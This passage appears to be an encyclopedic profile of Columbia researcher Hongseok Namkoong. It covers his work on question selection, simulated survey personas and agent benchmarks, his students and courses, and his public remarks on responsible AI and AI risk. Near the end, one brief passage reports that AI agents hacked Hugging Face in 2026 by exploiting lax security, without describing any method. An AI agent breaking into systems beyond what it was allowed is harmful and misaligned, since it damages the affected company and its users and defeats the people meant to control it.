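The experiments are stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues used exactly this size of problem, 10 actions and 500 decisions, and averaged the results over 500 tasks in each of two settings. One was fully synthetic, and the other combined headlines from a Microsoft news data set with simulated user features. Their algorithm had the lowest regret in both, beating two standard bandit algorithms and three simpler rules that used the same sequence model but did not generate the missing data. The comparison with those three suggests that the gain came from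 the generation step and not just from a better predictor. The method assumes that the site knows what kinds of users will arrive and has data from many similar tasks.

### Choosing questions

In *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of model to choose which questions to ask. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model, on questions and answers for many people or objects, shuffling the order of the questions and training the model to predict only the answers. For a new person or object, the model simulates possible answers to each available question and calculates how much each answer would reduce the uncertainty in its other predictions.

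Formally, the method picks the question x with the largest expected information gain:

gain(x) = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer to x

Uncertainty here means entropy, which is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. In a guessing game with eight equally likely objects, a question that splits them four and four reduces entropy by 1 bit, while a question that singles out one object reduces it by only 0.54 bits on average. The model never has to list the objects, because it measures uncertainty about the answers to a set of target questions.

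Always picking the best next question can miss one that is useful only because of the questions it leads to. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested a version that simulates several questions ahead. They proved that the simpler method loses at most 1/e, or about 37%, of the best plan's information gain if extra questions bring diminishing returns. Their model seemed to meet that condition in practice, but it isn't guaranteed to.

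They used three data sets:

| Data set | Hidden subject | Questions | Source of the answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twenty Questions | one of 800 objects | 1,200 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpinionQA | a survey respondent's political views | 1,498 | US survey respondents |
| EEDI | a student's ability in mathematics | 938 | students on a tutoring platform |

In each of 10,000 trials, the model could choose from 20 questions about a subject absent from its training data and predicted the answers to five others. It was more accurate than both comparison methods on all three data sets, and its stated confidence was close to its accuracy.

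Choosing questions carefully helped most when fewer than 30% of the population shared the subject's answer. In those cases, the relative gain in accuracy over random questions was more than ten times the overall gain on Twenty Questions and EEDI, and five times on OpinionQA. These are ratios of relative gains, so the improvement in percentage points may be much less dramatic. Looking several questions ahead beat the simpler method in every case.

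The training was essential, because a model with poor estimates of its own uncertainty chooses poor questions. When Wang and colleagues applied the same selection rule to the original Llama model on Twenty Questions, accuracy on the hard questions was almost 15% lower than with random selection. The tests used recorded answers, so they did not show how the system would perform with people answering live. The paper appeared at ICML 2025 and won a best paper award at an ICLR 2025 workshop on uncertainty and hallucination in foundation models.

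### Choosing data and running operations

Several of Namkoong's other projects since 2024 concern what data to collect. With Daksh Mittal and others, he developed a way to plan which cases to label. Thomson Yen, Andrew Siah and others worked with him on the mix of data for training a large model. Developers have usually chosen this mix by intuition or expensive trial and error. Their method tracks the uncertainty in predicting large training runs from small ones, then picks the mix, model size and training time for the next run by weighing cost against information.

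He also continued the work on adaptive experimentation that began at Facebook. With Ethan Che, Daniel Jiang and Jimmy Wang, he found that bandit algorithms often did worse than ordinary fixed experiments under practical conditions, such as when results arrive in batches or change over time. They proposed that experimenters specify their goals and constraints, then use a general optimizer to find the design. In their tests, this approach consistently outperformed fixed experiments.

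Other papers are closer to traditional operations research. Che, Jing Dong and Namkoong built queue simulators that let a computer calculate gradients, so it can improve a scheduling rule much as it trains a neural network.

### Simulated survey respondents

Because collecting answers from people is expensive, some researchers and companies have started asking language models instead. They give the model a persona (a description of an imaginary person) and have it answer as that person would. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a language model also writes the persona.

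Li and colleagues used census data to sample the age, sex and race of 1,000 imaginary residents of each state. They then had language models add detail in three ways. One version added facts from fixed categories, such as education and occupation. Another added open-ended traits, such as political views and hobbies. In the third, the model wrote a free-form description. Using six open models, including Llama 3.1 70B, they produced about a million personas.

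The results became less realistic as the models wrote more of the personas. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote the personas and answered for them, the basic census personas came closest to the real result of the 2024 presidential election. With the free descriptions, the Democrats won every state in the simulation, although they lost the real election. The same drift to the left appeared for 2016 and 2020, even though the models had probably seen those results in training. It also appeared when one model wrote the personas and another answered for them. Yi-34B, a model outside the main six, leaned strongly to the right.

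The effect also appeared outside elections. As personas became more detailed, they increasingly preferred an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one, liberal arts to science and engineering, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no real answers to compare with these, so the results show a trend but not the size of the error. For 500 questions from OpinionQA, they did have real answers, and the accuracy of the simulated opinions also depended on the type of persona.

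The wording of the descriptions may explain this result, since they were full of words such as "love", "proud" and "community" and rarely mentioned hardship. The extra detail in longer descriptions came from the model's tendencies rather than data about the population, even though it made them look more like real people. Wang and colleagues' system avoids this problem on OpinionQA by learning from real respondents' answers. Li and colleagues tested open models available by early 2025, so newer ones may have different biases.

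### Agents that should learn from experience

Yang, Yen and colleagues (2025) reused the million personas to test whether an AI agent can learn a simulated customer's tastes, which does not require the customer to be realistic. Their benchmark, BELA, presented in *Benchmarking In-context Experiential Learning Through Repeated Product Recommendations*, combines the personas with 71,000 Amazon products in about 2,000 categories.

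In each episode, the agent asks a customer questions and recommends one product from a category. GPT-4o plays the customer. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro have already scored how much that customer would like each product, from 0 to 100. The agent's regret is the best score minus the score of its recommendation. The customer then comments on the choice and returns for a different kind of product. If the agent has learned that the customer cares about natural materials, it should need fewer questions next time.

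Yang and colleagues released the benchmark in November 2025 and tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in a 2026 revision. Over 10 episodes, repeated with 40 random seeds, the models' recommendations improved within a conversation but not from one episode to the next. GPT-5.4 asked about as many questions at the end as at the start. In a separate test, the older GPT-4o also did not get better at judging its own confidence.

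To test whether the earlier conversations had contained anything useful, Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 five times in each episode, kept a run with good questions and used it as the starting point for the next episode. Regret then fell over the episodes, and the agent asked fewer questions. Selecting good runs would lower regret in every episode, but it would not by itself produce a steady fall. The useful information was therefore available, and the models failed to collect or use it without this selection.

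These results may not hold for the newest models. By October 2026, researchers were using *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) to test how well GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and other models learn across episodes.

*SynthTools* (2025), a project from Namkoong's group, is a framework for creating large numbers of artificial software tools, along with tasks whose results a program can check. Developers can use these to train and test agents without depending on real services. The researchers found that these environments also provided effective data for continued pretraining, in which a developer trains an existing language model further on new material.

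## Students, teaching and public statements on AI

Namkoong has done much of his research since 2023 with students at Columbia. He lists seven doctoral students on his December 2025 CV and co-advises four of them.

| Student | Department or division | Co-advisors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ari Boyarsky | Decision, Risk, and Operations | none |
| Tiffany Cai | Statistics | none |
| Yuanzhe Ma | Industrial Engineering and Operations Research | Garud Iyengar, Jay Sethuraman |
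| Daksh Mittal | Decision, Risk, and Operations | Jing Dong |
| Isaac Scheinfeld | Decision, Risk, and Operations | Hannah Li |
| Naimeng Ye | Decision, Risk, and Operations | Tianyi Peng |
| Thomson Yen | Decision, Risk, and Operations | none |

Cai began the doctorate in 2020 and was still on the Columbia statistics department's *Current PhD Students* list in September 2026. The group also had two postdocs at the end of 2025. Yanlin Qu worked with Namkoong and Assaf Zeevi, and Fangyu Wu belonged to a Columbia initiative on AI agents.

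Two of Namkoong's doctoral students had graduated by then, and both went to Meta. Ethan Che, whom Jing Dong co-advised, finished in 2025 and joined its adaptive experimentation team, where Namkoong had worked when the company was called Facebook. Yibo Zeng, whom Henry Lam co-advised, finished in 2024 and went to Meta's virtual reality labs. Kelly Zhang, a postdoc with Namkoong and Daniel Russo in 2023–24, became an assistant professor at Imperial College London.

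Some of the group's projects have first authors who had not yet started a doctorate. Gilbert Yang, a computer science student at Columbia, led BELA, the benchmark of repeated product recommendations, and Tommaso Castellani of the University of Chicago led SynthTools. Five earlier bachelor's and master's students have gone on to doctoral programmes at Princeton, Stanford, New York University, Berkeley and Illinois, according to the *Team* page of Namkoong's website.

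### Courses, LinkedIn and a new rank

Namkoong taught Business Analytics II to MBA and master's students from 2021 to 2025, and his doctoral course, Reliable Statistical Learning, in 2020, 2023 and 2025. In June 2026, his Columbia Business School faculty page listed the two courses under new titles, "Business Analytics II: Foundations of AI" and "Topics in Trustworthy AI", along with another course, "Foundations of AI for Business". He has also been a guest instructor in an MBA course on business and society, once with a vice president of YouTube and once with the chief AI officer of the consulting firm Accenture.

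In 2022, Namkoong also became a LinkedIn Scholar. His CV lists the role under the Trust and Responsible AI group, while his homepage lists it under the Core AI team. In 2025, he published a paper on fairness in recommender systems that combine several models. One of his co-authors was Natesh Pillai, who has worked as an engineer at LinkedIn and a professor of statistics at Harvard. The CV gives 2025 as the end of the LinkedIn post, but Columbia still listed it in June 2026, so he may still hold it.

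The CV also gives 2025 as the end of his post as assistant professor, but he stayed at Columbia, and it lists him as the university's PhD coordinator for 2025–26. The business school still listed him as an assistant professor in June 2026. By September it listed him as an associate professor, even beside older articles such as Sperling's *AI Deployment's Reality Check* (2025).

He was therefore probably promoted in the summer of 2026, though the school does not appear to have announced it. The new title does not necessarily mean he has tenure. Keum (2026), for example, was an untenured associate professor of management at the same school from 2022 to 2026.

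### Responsible AI in practice

In the fall of 2023, Namkoong organized Columbia Business School's workshop *Challenges in Operationalizing Responsible AI*. Responsible AI is a loose term for efforts to make AI systems fair, reliable and accountable. The workshop brought together academics and staff from companies including LinkedIn, Meta and the online lender Upstart. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits algorithms, reported that companies did not agree on what makes an audit acceptable or what to do with the results.

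Namkoong discussed the subject soon afterwards in an interview with Columbia Business School, warning that a model "can silently fail in unexpected ways". A credit model scoring an unfamiliar kind of applicant, for instance, will usually return a score with no sign of error, whereas a crash would alert the user.

He also argued that every data set is biased, because data are a by-product of a society with structural racism and unequal power. He compared data to roads and sewers, which are hard to change once people have built on them. He wanted a language in which lawyers, regulators and companies could describe these biases. The same year, he and his co-authors released WhyShift, an attempt at a technical version of such a language for distribution shifts.

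He said that people had no agreed definition of "responsible" and that he didn't use one consistently himself. He mostly thought of it as caring about optimal decisions and moving step by step from current practice towards something better. This leaves open whose interests determine what is optimal. For example, a lender and an applicant it rejected may judge the same credit model very differently.

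Namkoong thought that a company's efforts depend on its incentives. He gave LinkedIn as an example of a company with good incentives, because its business relies on users trusting it. He held his post there at the time, which the published interview does not mention. Banks have a legal incentive because they must give rejected loan applicants some explanation and may not discriminate, so large banks employ teams to check that their models comply.

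Namkoong called compliance with current law the "bare minimum". President Biden had just issued an executive order on AI, but Namkoong did not say whether he wanted new laws.

### The remark on "doomer debates"

When the interviewer asked what public discussion of AI had largely ignored, Namkoong criticized the "doomer debates" over whether AI will cause a catastrophe. "I have never seen a productive debate on that topic", he said, explaining that nobody came away with a deeper understanding. He also thought the people making progress in AI were somewhat separate from the people having these debates.

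This was why he chose operational practice as the workshop's subject. An employee who wants better safeguards has to persuade a boss's boss to pay for them, which was especially hard when interest rates were high. Namkoong said AI academics too often ignore such limits on resources, which are a central concern of operations management. He also thought MBA students would be good at this kind of persuasion.

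A defender of the debates could reply with Namkoong's own point about incentives. A bank that discriminates can expect lawsuits, so it has a reason to fix its model. A company whose AI contributed to a worldwide catastrophe would bear only a small part of the damage, so it has too little reason to prevent one. Companies also improve their practices by learning from failures, which is impossible if the first failure is irreversible. Someone then has to work out in advance which dangers deserve attention, and that requires arguing about events that have not happened. Namkoong had done something similar for self-driving cars when he and his co-authors simulated rare crashes instead of waiting for them to happen on the road.

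The two groups were also less separate than he suggested. In May 2023, the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That November, the British government held a summit on the dangers of advanced AI and set up an institute to test models for them. Concern about catastrophe therefore led to practical work of the kind Namkoong values. This is weaker evidence against his specific complaint that participants in debates learn nothing from one another.

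In this remark, he comments on the quality of the debates and does not estimate the risk. A person could believe a catastrophe is likely and still find the debates useless.

### Agents on fragile systems

A year later, Namkoong applied his concern about silent failure to hiring. In *How AI in the Workplace is Transforming Business School Education* (Pofeldt, 2024), he said that AI would soon find candidates, summarize interviews and recommend whom to hire. A recruiter who trusts it too much might reject a qualified person because of something the model made up. He said that neither the user nor the model can detect when its output is "junk", so AI was not yet reliable enough to make a series of decisions without human oversight.

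AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text, make such series of decisions. In the abstract of a 2025 talk at the Kellogg School of Management, Namkoong argued that even the best systems were bad at recognising and reducing their uncertainty. He cited OpenAI's admission that its research agent, DeepResearch, often failed to convey uncertainty accurately.

At a Columbia summit that Sperling described in December 2025, Namkoong said that AI agents could already edit spreadsheets, run analyses and start transactions, but that these abilities often outpaced companies' underlying systems. Many companies keep their data in separate places, run on old software and check entries inconsistently. An agent may find different addresses for the same customer in two databases, and a better language model will not fix that problem by determining which one is right. Namkoong expected agents to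 play a meaningful role in the coming years, but only if companies fixed these problems first.

Other speakers at the summit agreed with him. Ali Sadighian, a data science director at the chocolate maker Hershey, described data spread across disconnected systems and advised fixing the data. But some uses of AI produced gains without a general overhaul. Dante Donati, who teaches marketing at Columbia, presented experiments at a global online retailer in which a multilingual customer service chatbot raised sales by 11% to 16%. A chatbot that answers shoppers' questions probably depends less on a company's internal records than an agent that handles its accounts does.

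In 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. In Columbia Engineering's *Columbia Experts Urge Calm Amid AI Panic* (2026), Vishal Misra, the school's vice dean of AI, blamed lax security. If he is right, the incident supports part of Namkoong's warning about fragile systems. But Namkoong's concern was that such systems would make agents unreliable and slow their adoption. The published account of his remarks does not cover the danger that agents could be skilled enough to exploit the systems' weaknesses, as they did at Hugging Face.

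His view of adoption has held up better in some areas than in others. In September 2026, Costis Maglaras, the dean of the business school, similarly argued that new AI abilities reach companies within hours but take years of organizational change to produce lasting value. Software development moved faster, and by August 2026 the school was telling business leaders that they no longer needed a team to ship software, though they still had to manage one.

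### Predictions from early 2026

Namkoong made his most specific predictions in an early 2026 interview about healthcare, *Cracking AI's Healthcare Code* (Sperling, 2026). "We were promised Terminators and we got ChatGPT", he said. He saw only one standout success in medicine, software that transcribes and writes up notes. He blamed the lack of others partly on the data. Medical records are scattered across institutions and mix text with images and blood tests, so developers cannot simply collect more of them as they did with text from the internet. Companies also did not know whether to charge insurers per patient or per use.

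His other explanation was that models cannot tell when to hand a case to a human. Because they are overconfident, he said, no one truly trusts them with important decisions. He compared them with MBA students, who arrive knowing far less than a language model but become very competent over five years because they learn from experience and know how to resolve ambiguity. BELA gives this comparison some support, since the models his group tested in 2026 did not improve from one episode to the next.

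Namkoong also said that AI systems "can't make new discoveries". That was already wrong when the interview appeared. Google DeepMind had announced in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, its AI system for designing algorithms, had found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49.

He forecast that scaling and curating data would from then on bring mostly incremental gains, so progress would seem to stagnate for people who use AI products. Software development does not fit that forecast, since the school itself said that leaders could ship products without a team by August. He also worried about a technology bubble, which could set the field back by years if it burst suddenly.

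Namkoong expected companies to hire fewer new graduates for many kinds of office work, and he noted that AI was already taking over pure coding. But he saw "no way" that AI could do everything Columbia MBAs do ten years after graduating. It's too early to test that prediction, which he made in a Columbia Business School publication. He teaches MBA students at the school.

Namkoong does not appear to have published a view on how likely AI is to cause human extinction, whether developers should pause, or what regulation governments should adopt. In 2024 and 2025, he gave talks titled "AI: Opportunities and Risks" to a Columbia board and to alumni, but their text does not seem to be public. Most of his public comments appear in the business school's own publications, whose readers are mainly interested in companies.

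Some of his Columbia colleagues have been more direct. Suman Jana, a computer scientist who works on cybersecurity, told Columbia Engineering in September 2026 that recent claims about extinction were "highly speculative". Jana thought it more plausible that AI would make human conflict much worse, through cyberattacks or malicious biological research.
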